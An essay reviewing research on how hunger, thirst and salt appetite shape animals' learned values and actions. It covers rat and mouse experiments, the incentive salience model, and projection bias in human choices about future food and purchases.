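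Niv and colleagues trained rats on one action for one food over fifteen sessions to try to produce habits. They also wanted to avoid an ambiguity in experiments that end by testing rats when they are full. A full rat might press less because it values the food less, because it has less general drive, or because hunger was part of the situation that triggered the habit and is now missing. These explanations lead to different predictions when a rat goes from hungry to thirsty, or from sated to thirsty.

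In Niv and colleagues' first experiment, rats learned to press for a sucrose solution while hungry. At the test, seven were thirsty and six were still hungry. The thirsty rats pressed less (F = 8.3), although they afterwards drank about as much sucrose as the hungry ones. The researchers infer that the change from hunger to thirst had removed part of the stimulus that triggered the habit. In the second experiment, 19 rats learned to press for sucrose pellets or sucrose solution while neither hungry nor thirsty. Thirst later made them drink more of the solution but not eat more of the pellets. It had no detectable effect on pressing for either, perhaps because the effects of more drive and a less familiar situation cancelled each other out.

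The second result is hard to interpret because the rats had never consumed sucrose while thirsty before the test. A goal-directed rat that still had to learn the value of sucrose when thirsty would also have pressed at the old rate. Niv and colleagues reply that tasting the food in the new state does not affect behaviour after long training, citing Dickinson and colleagues, among others. But the last experiment in the Dickinson paper shows that tasting can affect behaviour if the rats taste enough of the food. The drop in the first experiment is better evidence for habit, because rats with moderate training do not usually press less just because their state has changed. In the second experiment, the rats' visits to the magazine tended to follow the value of the sucrose, but the tendency was not significant with four or five rats in a group. The experimenters had also put the rats in the empty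 chamber several times before the test to weaken Pavlovian associations, which may have weakened the effect on visits too.

### The orbitofrontal cortex

In all these experiments, a rat that eats the food in a new state both reacts to it and learns from the reaction. Baltz and colleagues tried to separate the reaction from the learning in mice. The mice pressed a left lever to get access to a right lever, which delivered sucrose when pressed. The measure of interest was how much they pressed the left lever, the action further from the sucrose.

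Mice that went without food for only two hours a day during training later went without it for sixteen. Some then got free sucrose for an hour. In a five-minute test the next day, in which pressing earned nothing, these mice pressed more than mice that had not drunk sucrose in the hungrier state (F = 4.96). Drinking the sucrose somewhere else worked about as well as drinking it in the training chamber, but time in the chamber without sucrose did not have this effect. When the researchers instead cut the time without food from sixteen hours to two, mice that had drunk sucrose in the less hungry state pressed less than mice that had stayed hungry.

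The researchers then used a virus to make neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a brain region just above the eyes, respond to a drug that quietened them. They gave the drug only before the session with free sucrose. The treated mice still licked more when they were hungrier and less when they were fuller, much as untreated mice did. The next day, when the drug was no longer acting, they did not adjust their pressing to match. The drug changed the effect of hunger on pressing for both the increase (F = 5.54) and the decrease (F = 4.16), though these values are only modestly above the significance threshold of about 4. When the mice from the first of these experiments could earn sucrose again, they did press more, so they had not lost the ability to adjust.

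Hunger therefore changed how the treated mice reacted to sucrose in the mouth, but not the value they relied on a day later. Turning that reaction into a preference seems to take a further step that involves the orbitofrontal cortex.

The timing of that step is less certain. Baltz and colleagues used light to silence the same region only while mice were drinking, and gave a matched group the same light at times unrelated to drinking. The matched group later pressed significantly less than in training. The other group's decrease fell just short of significance, but the two groups did not differ significantly when compared directly (p = 0.14). Light during drinking also shortened the first bout of licking after each delivery. The evidence that the cortex matters during the hour with sucrose is therefore stronger than the evidence that it matters during the drinking itself.

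### Does the rat only lack a belief?

A rat that has never drunk sucrose while thirsty may not know how good it is in that state. The essay *incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* gives this explanation and contrasts these rats with salt-deprived rats that did act as if they knew. Rigoli (December 2025) likewise thinks Balleine's full rats valued the food because they had only ever eaten it when hungry. Those rats stopped pressing after a few trials once pressing brought food again. If this explanation is right, the experiments show ignorance rather than a conflict between what an animal prefers and what its body needs.

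The distinction between fundamental and derived preferences makes the objection more precise. A preference is fundamental if no other preference of the agent, together with the agent's beliefs, grounds or justifies it. Strohmaier and Messerli's *Preference Change* gives the example of someone choosing between two lottery tickets. The person is indifferent at first, then learns that the ticket on the left is the winning one and clearly prefers it. This new preference is derived, because it follows from this belief and from a preference for winning that the person had all along.

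Suppose a rat fundamentally prefers drinks that taste good or relieve its thirst. Its preference for pressing the sucrose lever would then be derived from that preference and a belief about what sucrose is like for a thirsty rat. Without that belief, thirst cannot change the derived preference. The fundamental preference agrees with the drive throughout, and one taste of sucrose makes the derived preference agree too, much as learning the winning number does for the person with the tickets.

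This explains the lever results very well. It shows why experience of the food matters, why the rat has to be in the right state when it has that experience, and why what it learns when it isn't thirsty does not carry over to when it is. The experiments with longer training fit too, since a rat that has eaten many good pellets while hungry has more reason to expect the next one to be good. The mice with a quietened orbitofrontal cortex are not a serious problem either, because although they tasted the sucrose, they may have failed to store what they learned.

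The objection can also explain some exceptions. Lopez and Paredes-Olay discuss a 1996 experiment in which Shipley and Colwill trained hungry rats to make one response for pellets and another for sucrose solution. When thirsty, the rats favoured the sucrose response even though they had not drunk sucrose in that state, and drinking it while thirsty did not strengthen the preference. Lopez and Paredes-Olay suggest that the rats had often drunk water when thirsty and treated the weak, 8 per cent solution as something similar, so they would already have had the relevant belief. But the rats in Dickinson and Dawson's experiment were presumably familiar with water too, so this explanation also has to account for why they did not make the same inference. The strength of the solution may be the reason, though this would need a direct test.

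The change from thirst to hunger is another exception. Rats that were trained with sucrose and salt water while thirsty favoured the action that had earned sucrose as soon as they were hungry. This may be because thirsty rats eat less dry food and so become hungry too, as Niv and colleagues point out. If so, the rats had already drunk sucrose while somewhat hungry.

"Belief" may not be the right word for what the rat gains by tasting. The objection assumes that the rat already had a general preference for good or thirst-quenching drinks, and that it combined this preference with a fact it learned about sucrose. Tasting might instead give the rat a new liking for sucrose in that state, one that doesn't depend on any other preference. Strohmaier and Messerli note that if we have to keep justifying our preferences, we eventually reach a point where we just like one thing more than another. Tasting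 might change the rat's preferences at that level. The lever experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations, because under both the rat presses according to what it has tasted. They do show that present thirst alone does not determine the value of sucrose to the rat.

The objection has more trouble explaining the rat's behavior at the magazine. If a full rat keeps pressing because it doesn't know that pellets are now worth less to it, it should keep opening the magazine for the same reason. One could reply that opening the magazine is a Pavlovian response and doesn't depend on beliefs about the value of food. That is plausible, but it means accepting most of the two-system view. Hunger would then act directly on one kind of response, while a learned preference that hadn't adjusted to the change controlled another. The rat's preferences would be consistent with each other and still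 separate from its drives.

The other possibility is that the rat has the knowledge but uses it only for responses close to the food. Balleine's explanation in terms of the food's features could apply here, if hunger directly changes the value of only those features that a rat notices just before eating. This would keep everything within one system, but it would mean giving up the idea that the rat has a single estimate of what a pellet is worth.

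The effects of signals are also evidence that the rats did not simply lack knowledge. Burton and Balleine cite work in which hungry rats learned to associate a signal or a chamber with a nutritious fluid. When the rats were later thirsty, these signals made them more likely to respond. Although the rats had not needed the fluid as a drink during training, they had learned enough about it for the signals to affect them when they were thirsty. A thirsty rat in Dickinson and Dawson's experiment may therefore have already known something about sucrose that was relevant to its thirst, in a form that could influence its reaction to a signal but not the value it used to choose an action.

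Hunger, though a basic drive, also involves some learning. Besides the work on rat pups, Burton and Balleine cite a 1964 study by Moll in which young rats ate too little to meet their needs the first time they went without food, and soon learned to eat more. An adult rat's immediate response to a food signal may therefore also depend on something it learned, probably early in life and about food in general. If so, the rat's response at the magazine would depend on a lifetime of eating when hungry, while its lever pressing would depend on the occasions when it had eaten that particular food in its present state.

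## Rats that approach a salt signal they had learned to avoid

Adult rats have a lifetime of experience with hunger and thirst, a problem experimenters can largely avoid by studying salt appetite instead. Laboratory food contains plenty of sodium, so the rats almost never run short of it, and experimenters can use drugs to give a rat the first strong salt appetite of its life. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) did this to rats that had learned to avoid a signal for very salty water.

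### From avoidance to approach

Each of the twelve rats had a tube through which the experimenters could squirt liquid into its mouth. When a metal lever came out of the chamber wall, together with a sound, a squirt of 9 per cent salt solution followed. This solution is about three times as salty as seawater, and it made the rats gape in disgust. A squirt of pleasant sucrose solution followed another lever, which was on the opposite wall and had its own sound, and no liquid followed a third lever. Nothing a rat did to the levers changed what it received.

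After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away from the salt lever when it appeared and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall. They approached the sucrose lever and nibbled it. One night the experimenters injected the rats with furosemide and deoxycorticosterone, which imitate the body's signals of a sodium shortage. The next day the experimenters presented the levers without any liquid, so the rats could not discover that salt now tasted good.

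When the salt lever first appeared that day, the rats approached it and began to sniff and nibble it within seconds. The change from their earlier behaviour was large (F = 29.4, p = 0.001), and they pushed the lever down more than ten times as often as on any previous day. They were about as attracted to the sucrose lever as before and almost entirely ignored the control lever, so the drugs had not simply made them more active or more interested in levers. Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that learning to approach the sucrose lever may have made it easier to approach another one, but that does not explain why the rats approached the salt lever and not the control.

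Later that day the salt squirts resumed. The rats made the mouth and paw movements typical of pleasant tastes about 40 times as often as before, and their signs of disgust fell by more than half. Yet they did not approach the lever any more than they had before tasting the salt. After several days with free access to salt, their attraction to the lever partly reversed, although they had not tasted the 9 per cent solution again.

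This looks like the opposite of the lever-pressing results. Rats that went from hungry to thirsty had to drink sucrose while thirsty before they would work harder for it. These rats changed their behaviour before tasting anything in the new state, and tasting had no further effect. The change also went against all their earlier experience with strong salt. Animals can therefore sometimes react suitably to a new need without relevant experience, which makes it harder to explain the lever-pressing results by ignorance alone.

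The experiment did not measure the rats' learned preferences, because nothing they did earned salt. Chewing the lever had never brought salt any sooner, so it counts as a Pavlovian response. The same rats might still have refused to work for salt. The evidence that preference and drive can diverge in this case comes from comparing the experiment with others.

### "Wanting" and "liking"

Kent Berridge and his colleagues describe the change in the rats with the words "liking" and "wanting", which they put in quotation marks to show a technical meaning. *Dissecting components of reward* (Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge, 2009) divides reward into "liking", "wanting" and learning. "Liking" is the pleasure that a reward produces when it arrives. In rats, experimenters measure it by movements such as sticking out the tongue and licking the paws, and disgust by gaping and shaking the head. "Wanting",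 or incentive salience, is the quality that makes a reward or its signal grab attention and attract the animal.

Incentive salience is easy to confuse with incentive value. In *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009) distinguish incentive salience, or "wanting", from wanting in the everyday sense, which depends on what the agent expects the outcome to be like. The two usually support the same behaviour, but Zhang and colleagues think they diverge in people who feel drawn to a drug that they expect to give them little pleasure.

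*Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* traces the idea to the psychologists Dalbir Bindra and Frederick Toates. In the 1970s, Bindra proposed that a signal for a reward takes on some of the reward's power to motivate. In the 1980s, Toates added that this power depends on the animal's current bodily state, much as food tastes better to a hungry person. On this view, hunger can make a bakery's sign more attractive without any new learning about bread.

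The rats clearly came to "want" the salt lever, but we cannot separate this from "liking" in this experiment, because more than 80 per cent of them made "liking" movements late in the lever's presentation, before any salt had arrived. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in an earlier experiment from their laboratory, in which tones signalled salt and sucrose. When the rats first had a salt appetite, neurons in the ventral pallidum, a region deep in the brain involved in reward, fired at least as strongly to the salt tone as to the sucrose tone, again before the rats had tasted salt in that state.

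The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls objects to dividing motivation from pleasure in this way. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025), he argues that the same genes and brain systems define both the rewards that animals work for and the rewards that produce emotion when they arrive. He also holds that an animal that has eaten a food until it is full will not act to get that food the next time it is offered. This is compatible with incentive learning, although it seems to conflict with Balleine's full rats, which kept pressing for pellets. An animal that fills up on a food has a chance to learn the food's new value as it becomes full. Rolls also regards the rodent brain as a much poorer model of the human brain than the macaque's, which gives him a reason not to apply the rat results to people.

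To find the brain basis of the change, Robinson and Berridge measured Fos, a protein that marks recently active neurons, in another 21 rats. In one part of the nucleus accumbens, Fos was 1,700 per cent higher in rats that saw the salt lever during a salt appetite than in rats in their normal state. Salt appetite without the lever produced smaller increases in fewer regions. These results fit the idea that the signal and the bodily state work together. However, 21 rats is a small sample for four conditions, and Fos cannot show that the active regions caused the approach.

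Berridge's theory gives a large role to dopamine, which acts on the nucleus accumbens. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors there had no effect on rats' salt appetite, although inactivating the region reduced their motivation for salt. This is a difficulty for the theory but doesn't refute it, because appetite for salt and attraction to a signal for salt may depend on different chemistry.

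### How a bodily state could reverse a learned value

Many models of learning store a value for each signal and adjust it a little whenever the outcome turns out better or worse than expected. The stored value of the salt lever would be negative after training, and it could rise only once the rat had tasted salt and found it better than expected. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a factor, κ (kappa), that represents the animal's present bodily state. In slightly simplified notation, the incentive salience W of a signal is

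W = f(r, κ) + γV

Here r is the learned value of the reward due at this step and V is the learned value of what comes after it. The number γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The factor κ is always positive. It equals 1 when the animal is in the same state as during training, exceeds 1 when an appetite has grown, and is below 1 when the appetite has shrunk. Zhang and colleagues give f two possible forms:

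multiplicative: f(r, κ) = κr

additive: f(r, κ) = r + log κ

In their simulation of an unpleasant outcome, the learned value falls towards −1.3 and reaches about −1.25 after ten steps. If we use this value as r and take natural logarithms, the two forms give the following results for some of the simulation's κ values.

| κ | κr | r + log κ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.13 | −3.55 |
| 1 | −1.25 | −1.25 |
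| 2 | −2.50 | −0.56 |
| 4 | −5.00 | +0.14 |
| 5 | −6.25 | +0.36 |

The multiplicative form cannot make the salt lever attractive, because multiplying the lever's negative value by a positive κ always gives a negative result. With κ = 5, it makes the lever five times as repulsive, but the rats approached it. The additive form gives a positive value once κ exceeds about 3.5, if the logarithm is natural. With base 10, even κ = 5 would leave the lever at −0.55.

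A negative κ would also reverse the sign in the multiplicative form, but Zhang and colleagues reject this because it would reverse the ranking too. Suppose three salt solutions have values of −1, −2 and −3. Multiplying by −1 gives 1, 2 and 3, so the most disgusting solution becomes the best. Adding 4 to each gives 3, 2 and 1, which preserves the order. Zhang and colleagues think the best of a group often stays the best when a change of state makes the whole group better or worse. They keep the multiplicative form for rewards that become more or less attractive without changing sign, such as food as hunger grows. Robinson and Berridge use the additive form for the salt lever. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* offers some independent support for the additive form, citing earlier work suggesting that taste and the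 need for sodium combine additively. However, that work concerned the taste of salt, and a learned signal might behave differently.

The additive form gives the control lever too high a value. This lever signalled nothing, so its learned value should be about 0. Adding log 5 would raise that to 1.61, well above the salt lever's 0.36, yet the rats ignored the control lever. Zhang and colleagues avoid this result by giving each appetite its own κ, which acts mainly on the relevant reward and its signals. They list how the brain matches appetites to signals as a problem for future models.

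A single stored value doesn't contain enough information to match them. A lever that signalled a bitter squirt could also have a value of −1.25, and a salt appetite should not change that value. So the rat must remember which lever goes with a salty taste. Robinson and Berridge accept this, and suggest that the brain works out the lever's new appeal from that memory and the body's current state. The κ model describes the size and direction of the change, but most of the explanation lies in whatever connects a sodium shortage to the memory of saltiness.

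### Earlier experiments on salt and lever pressing

Psychologists had studied first-time salt appetites long before 2013. Dayan, in *Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, describes a 1989 experiment in which Berridge and Jay Schulkin gave rats salt and sucrose solutions, one flavoured bitter and the other sour. They then made the rats strongly need salt for the first time. The rats preferred the flavour that had accompanied salt when they were offered both flavours in plain water. Robinson and Berridge also cite studies in which rats with a new salt appetite went straight back to a place where they had received salt.

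Lever pressing could also change immediately. In 1968 Krieckhaus and Wolf found that sodium-depleted rats pressed a lever more if it had accompanied salt. The rats may have pressed more because the lever signaled salt, or because they chose pressing as a way to get salt. Only the second explanation would conflict with the hunger and thirst experiments, because the rats would have chosen an action for an outcome whose new value they had not yet learned.

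Anthony Dickinson and D. J. Nicholas studied this question in 1983. Steven Byrnes's essay *incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* gives a simplified description of their design. Rats could get salt water behind one door and plain water behind another. For some rats, pressing a lever opened the salt-water door, while the plain-water door opened by itself from time to time. For the rest, the lever opened the plain-water door and the salt-water door opened by itself. Overall, the two doors opened equally often.

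When the experimenters induced a salt appetite and disconnected the lever, both groups pressed about equally. Their pressing still depended on the salt appetite and on how often they had received salt water during training. The appetite had therefore made the rats press more, but whether pressing had produced salt water or plain water made no difference. A goal-directed action should depend on what it has produced. Robinson and Berridge likewise cite work by Dickinson as evidence that rats that have a salt appetite for the first time do not pursue actions that would bring them salt until they have tasted it in that state.

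These results also make it less likely that salt is a special case. Byrnes considers whether rats have an inborn response to salt shortage with no equivalent for sucrose and thirst. If that were the whole explanation, a salt appetite should have favoured the action that had earned salt.

### Pavlovian signals or nearness

On Dickinson and Balleine's two-system account, the salt lever could attract a salt-deprived rat immediately because approaching it was a Pavlovian response. A goal-directed action for salt would have had to wait until the rat tasted salt again. Burton and Balleine therefore group the salt experiment with the 1983 experiment, as cases where a signal for something the animal did not need during training motivates it once the need arises. On this view, the extra lever pressing in the 1983 experiment was a general effect of being in a place that signals salt.

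Byrnes, who studies motivation in the brain to help control future AI, thinks that the distinction between signals and actions matters more to experimenters than to rats. In his account, the hypothalamus and brainstem contain inborn rules, such as one that makes salt attractive to an animal short of sodium. These regions have little information about the future, so they depend on two types of prediction from the parts of the brain that learn. A general prediction of how well things are going can reach far ahead, but the brain has to learn from experience what is good in each state. Predictions of specific bodily events, such as salt reaching the tongue, can trigger the inborn rules, but they fade quickly when there are delays, distractions or further steps before the outcome.

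According to Byrnes, the salt lever worked because it was so close in time to the salt. The lever stayed out for eight seconds, and the squirt came as it withdrew. He assumes that what the rat learned in the last moment of the signal carried over to its start. A rat that presses a lever for sucrose has to walk to the magazine and push open the flap, and by his account these steps are enough to keep the lever from triggering the inborn rule for thirst. The rat's bodily state takes effect when it reaches the flap, where the food or drink is close. Byrnes explains Dickinson's melon in the same way. The thought of distant melon did not trigger a prediction of nausea, but the cut slices did.

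His account also explains the 1983 experiment. The walk to the door was too long for pressing to become closely linked to the taste of salt, but the cage had been present whenever the rats drank. Being in the cage was therefore enough to excite a salt-deprived rat, and pressing the lever was an obvious thing for an excited rat to do.

Byrnes is not certain of this explanation. He suggests the rats may have been slightly short of salt at times and noticed a faint saltiness in their food, which would have taught them that salt is good when they need it. Lopez and colleagues' results make this more plausible. Tasting a drink while not thirsty had no detectable effect on its value during thirst, so 50 disgusting squirts given to well-fed rats might not have erased what they had learned earlier during a salt shortage. But if the rats had learned the value of salt, they should also have used it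 to choose actions, and the 1983 result counts against that.

An experiment that only added a delay between the salt lever and the squirt would do little to distinguish the two accounts, because both predict that a new salt appetite would then have less effect. Dayan's model, a two-system account, has an inborn route that responds immediately to changes in bodily state but contributes less as the time between signal and outcome grows. The multiplicative form of the κ model makes a similar prediction because κ changes only the reward due at the next step. Suppose one signal leads to another and then to sucrose worth 1, with γ = 0.9. If κ rises from 1 to 2, the value of the later signal rises from 1 to 2, but the value of the earlier one stays at 0.9.

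Byrnes and the two-system account differ on what happens when an action brings salt into the mouth at once. Byrnes holds that thinking of an action can trigger a bodily prediction, just as a sound can, if the result follows soon enough. A rat that develops a salt appetite should then immediately perform more of an action that has led straight to salt. On the two-system account, the rat shouldn't increase a goal-directed action until it has tasted salt in the new state. The existing experiments don't settle this, because the rats' actions had delayed results or the lever was itself a signal for salt.

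To distinguish between the accounts, experimenters could train thirsty rats to push one lever left or right. One direction would immediately deliver a squirt of salty water, and the other would deliver plain water just as quickly. The salt solution would have to be weak, since rats won't work for the 9 per cent one. Because both liquids come from the same lever in the same place, any general attraction to the lever or the chamber should increase both movements equally. The experimenters would then use devaluation to check that the rats knew which direction earned which liquid, induce a salt appetite for the first time, and test the rats without delivering either liquid.

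If the rats immediately favoured the salt direction, that would support Byrnes. A defender of the two-system account could still reply that the feeling of moving left had itself become a signal for salt. The experimenters could test this by making leftward movements prevent salt that would otherwise arrive. If the rats kept moving left anyway, the response would look Pavlovian. If the salt-deprived rats favoured neither direction until they had tasted salt again, nearness alone would not explain the difference, and the result would support the two-system account.

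## People choosing today what they will eat next week

The rats in these experiments worked for an outcome that was due within seconds. People often choose food for a time when their hunger will be different, as when they shop for the week. *Predicting Hunger* (Read and van Leeuwen, 1998) tested whether present hunger affects such choices even when it won't affect what the person wants later.

The experimenters offered a free snack to 200 employees of banks, insurance companies, a hospital, a university and several shops in Amsterdam. People could have an apple, a banana, crisps, coated nuts, a Mars bar or a Snickers bar. They chose either just after lunch or late in the afternoon, and knew at which of these two times they would receive the snack a week later. This gave four groups of 50, one for each combination of being hungry or full when choosing and hungry or full when the snack arrived.

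A week later, the experimenters came back at the promised time and let everyone choose again from all the snacks. Some people felt they ought to take what they had first picked. The experimenters told them they could have anything and showed them a list containing only names, to suggest that no one had recorded their earlier choices.

| Hunger at first choice | Hunger a week later | Chose a less healthy snack in advance | Chose a less healthy snack on the day |
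|---|---|---|---|
| hungry | hungry | 78% | 92% |
| full | hungry | 56% | 88% |
| hungry | full | 42% | 82% |
| full | full | 26% | 70% |

The last column follows from the rates at which people in each group changed their minds.

When choosing a snack in advance, people allowed for their future hunger. Those who would get the snack late in the afternoon chose a less healthy one about 33 percentage points more often than those who would get it after lunch (F = 23.6). But people who were hungry when they chose also picked a less healthy snack 19 percentage points more often than people who were full (F = 8.5). The two effects were additive.

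Read and van Leeuwen conclude that people misjudge what they will want in both directions. Hungry people choosing for a time when they would be full picked a less healthy snack 16 percentage points more often than people who were full both times. Full people choosing for a time when they would be hungry picked one 22 points less often than people who were hungry both times. The evidence for the first error is weaker, because with 50 people in each group, a 16-point difference would not be significant by itself (p is about 0.09), whereas a 22-point difference would.

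The experiment also relied on the time of day to make people hungry or full. Office workers are both hungrier and more tired at half past four than after lunch, so tiredness may explain some of the apparent effect of present hunger.

### Changes of mind on the day

About 70 of the 99 people who had chosen fruit in advance switched to a less healthy snack on the day. Only about five of the other 101 switched to fruit. Hunger on the day made people more likely to switch from fruit, but most of those who had just had lunch switched too.

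A mistake about future appetite cannot explain all of this. The people who were full both times could predict their appetite by consulting the one they had, yet the share choosing a less healthy snack rose from 26 to 70 per cent. Read and van Leeuwen attribute the rise to an immediacy effect, an extra weight that people give to whatever they can have now. In the model they use, a person multiplies all later benefits by a number β between 0 and 1. In their example, the healthy option brings a benefit of 25 in the period when the person receives it and 200 in the next, and the unhealthy option brings 100 in each. With β = 0.5, the values are:

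| | Healthy | Unhealthy |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing for now | 25 + 0.5 × 200 = 125 | 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 150 |
| Choosing in advance | 0.5 × (25 + 200) = 112.5 | 0.5 × (100 + 100) = 100 |

The person plans to eat the fruit and then takes the chocolate, despite having judged correctly how good each will be. Read and van Leeuwen compare this with smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette. They know how strong the desire is because they are feeling it, but they demand self-control from their future selves that they won't exercise now.

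The difference between advance choices and choices on the day combines the immediacy effect with any mistake people made about how hungry they would be. Comparing advance choices with each other avoids this problem, because everyone was choosing for a week ahead.

### The formula for projection bias

Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, turned the pattern in the advance choices into a model. They propose that people know in which direction their tastes will change but underestimate by how much, and they call this projection bias. Their model starts from a state-dependent utility function, here written u(c, s), where c is what the person consumes. Someone now in state s′ who predicts the utility of c in a future state s arrives at

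ũ(c, s | s′) = (1 − α) u(c, s) + α u(c, s′)

The number α lies between 0 and 1 and measures the strength of the bias. At 0 the prediction is correct, and at 1 the person expects to feel exactly as they do now.

Take a chocolate bar that is worth 2 to someone who is full and 10 to the same person when hungry. The formula gives these predictions:

| α | Hungry now, full later (true value 2) | Full now, hungry later (true value 10) |
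|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 10 | 2 |

Whether the bias leads to a bad choice depends on the alternative. Suppose an apple is worth 5 in either state. With α = 0.5, the hungry person orders chocolate for after lunch, when they will prefer the apple. The full person misjudges the chocolate by the same amount but still ranks it above the apple, and so correctly orders chocolate for the late afternoon. In this example, the hungry person chooses wrongly once α exceeds 0.375, and the full person only once it exceeds 0.625.

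We can get a rough α from the snack experiment if we treat the shares as utilities. The two groups whose hunger did not change differed by 52 points. Hungry people choosing for a time when they would be full differed by 16 points from those who were full both times, which gives an α of 16/52, or about 0.3. Full people choosing for a hungry afternoon differed by 22 points from those who were hungry both times, which gives 22/52, or about 0.4. Shares of a group are not utilities, so we can conclude little more than that the bias was partial.

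Loewenstein and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people who owned a coffee mug asked $6.37 for it on average, while people without one offered $1.85. The owners guessed that buyers would offer $3.93, and the buyers guessed that owners would ask $4.39, although both groups earned a reward for accurate guesses. Each guess lies a little under halfway from the right answer to the guesser's own price, as it would with an α of about 0.45. However, the participants were predicting strangers' prices rather than their own choices in another state.

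The calculation from the snack experiment treats the advance choices of the two matched groups as their true preferences, as Loewenstein and colleagues do for the sake of argument. We could instead use their choices on the day, when the same two groups differed by only 22 points. By that standard, people choosing in advance had, if anything, overestimated how much their future hunger would affect them, which is the opposite of projection bias. A ceiling effect may explain much of this, since hunger can add little when most people take chocolate or crisps anyway. Still, the size of the bias depends on which choices we count as true preferences.

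Loewenstein and colleagues acknowledge that a single α is too simple. It implies that someone who is neither thirsty nor addicted to cocaine predicts both states equally badly, and that a hungry person is no worse at imagining fullness than a full person is at imagining hunger. They also assume that people never notice their own bias. A shopper may know that she buys too much on an empty stomach and still misjudge each item, and describing her would need a more complicated model.

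The same formula also fits other bodily states. *Projection Bias in Effort Choices* (2021) applies it to tiredness, so that a fresh worker underestimates how unpleasant the last hour of work will be, and a tired worker dreads further work more than a fresh one does.

### Coats ordered on cold days

In *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007) looked for the bias outside the laboratory, in about two million catalogue orders for cold-weather clothing. The relevant state is how cold the buyer is, and a return is a sign that the buyer came to value the item less than expected.

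In Loewenstein and colleagues' model of durable goods, a biased buyer overestimates the value of an item by

α × D × (m₁ − m̄)

where D is the number of days the item will last, m₁ is what a day's use seems worth on the day of the order, and m̄ is what it is worth on an average day. If a coat lasts 100 days and is worth 1 on an average day but 1.6 on a freezing one, a buyer with α = 0.5 overvalues it by 0.5 × 100 × 0.6 = 30. The coat is really worth 100, but on the freezing day this buyer would pay up to 130. Once it arrives in milder weather, it may no longer seem worth its price.

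Buyers who predict their future tastes correctly should not return more of what they order on cold days. They might return less, since cold days tend to follow one another and they would soon use a new winter coat. Conlin and colleagues found that when the temperature on the order date was 30°F lower, the probability of a return was 3.95 per cent higher. They also fitted the formula to the data and estimated α at about 0.5, which puts predicted tastes halfway between present and future ones. The effect on returns can be small even when α is large, because most people who order a winter coat want one whatever the weather.

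Cold weather may also attract less committed customers, who would return more orders even if they predicted their tastes correctly. And a buyer who overestimates how cold the winter will be will behave much like one who overestimates how much they will like a coat, so the estimate of α does not distinguish the two errors.

Similarly, *Projection Bias in the Car and Housing Markets*, which draws on more than forty million vehicle transactions, reports that the weather at the time of purchase strongly affects whether people buy a convertible, a four-wheel drive or a black car. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Seduction of a Sunny Day*, owners traded in convertibles sooner if they had bought them during a warm spell. The researchers ruled out that people who already wanted a convertible were waiting for a sunny day, but they attribute the effect to "projection bias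 or salience". Sunshine may draw buyers' attention to the folding roof without changing how often they expect to want it down.

### How well the hunger result holds up

Other studies have found results consistent with the snack experiment. Loewenstein and colleagues cite two that support the folk wisdom about shopping on an empty stomach, and others that fit projection bias for thirst, pain, fear, sexual arousal and heroin craving. None of these studies repeated the snack experiment, though, and its effect of present hunger comes from a single sample of 200 people.

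Some other claims about hunger have not replicated. A 2006 experiment found that people who could smell freshly baked cookies paid less attention to the risk of losing a gamble. Festjens, Bruyneel and Dewitte, in *An appetite for risk?*, tried to reproduce the increase in risk-taking at bad odds, once with food and once with money, and failed both times. *No effect of hunger on attentional capture by food cues* reports that hunger did not make pictures of food more distracting, and suggests that the hunger people reach in a laboratory may be too mild to have this effect. Neither result concerns choices for a later time, but they are a reason not to rely on the exact size of the effect in the snack experiment, where hunger was also mild.

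### A distorted preference or a wrong forecast

If people's advance choices show what they really preferred, a present drive can distort a preference about another time. Of the people who chose after lunch what to eat on an afternoon the next week when they would be hungry, 44 per cent chose fruit, but only 12 per cent took it when the afternoon came. Their earlier preference differed from what they wanted when hungry, though part of the change came from the food being available immediately. The earlier preference still depended on their drives, because it shifted with the hunger they felt while choosing and, in the right direction, with the hunger they expected.

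The rats whose hunger changed after training mistakenly kept using a value from an earlier state, while these Dutch office workers leaned towards the value for their present one. They have presumably eaten chocolate bars both hungry and full many times, so a lack of incentive learning is not a good explanation of their error.

The result counts slightly against the view that drives affect goal-directed choice only through learned values. On that view, present hunger does not directly set the value of food, so it should not alter an order for next week. The view could still be right, because the experimenters showed people the snacks before they chose, and hunger may have strengthened a Pavlovian attraction to the sight of them. If so, the effect should shrink when people choose from a written list.

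These choices can also be read as showing no divergence between preference and drive. On this reading, the person has one state-dependent utility function throughout but mispredicts either how hungry they will be or how much hunger will matter. Loewenstein and colleagues' model comes close to this, since they assume that the person's true preferences are consistent over time and attribute all the inconsistency to misprediction. They add that assuming people misjudge the future state instead of its effect would make little difference.

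Suppose the hungry person in the chocolate example thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of still being hungry after next week's lunch. The expected utility of the chocolate is then 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6, the same value the formula gives for α = 0.5. In general, a biased person values a snack the same way as an unbiased person who thinks their present state has a probability α of holding when they eat it. Snack choices alone therefore cannot distinguish the two.

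Few people probably expected to be hungry right after lunch, so the first kind of bad forecast is unlikely here. The second is more plausible, because people may know they will be full and still fail to imagine how little they will want chocolate. That would be a false belief about their future wants, and their underlying preferences would still match their drives. An experimenter could test this by asking people to predict how much they will enjoy each snack. If hungry people correctly predicted that chocolate would disappoint them after lunch and ordered it anyway, a bad forecast could not be the reason.

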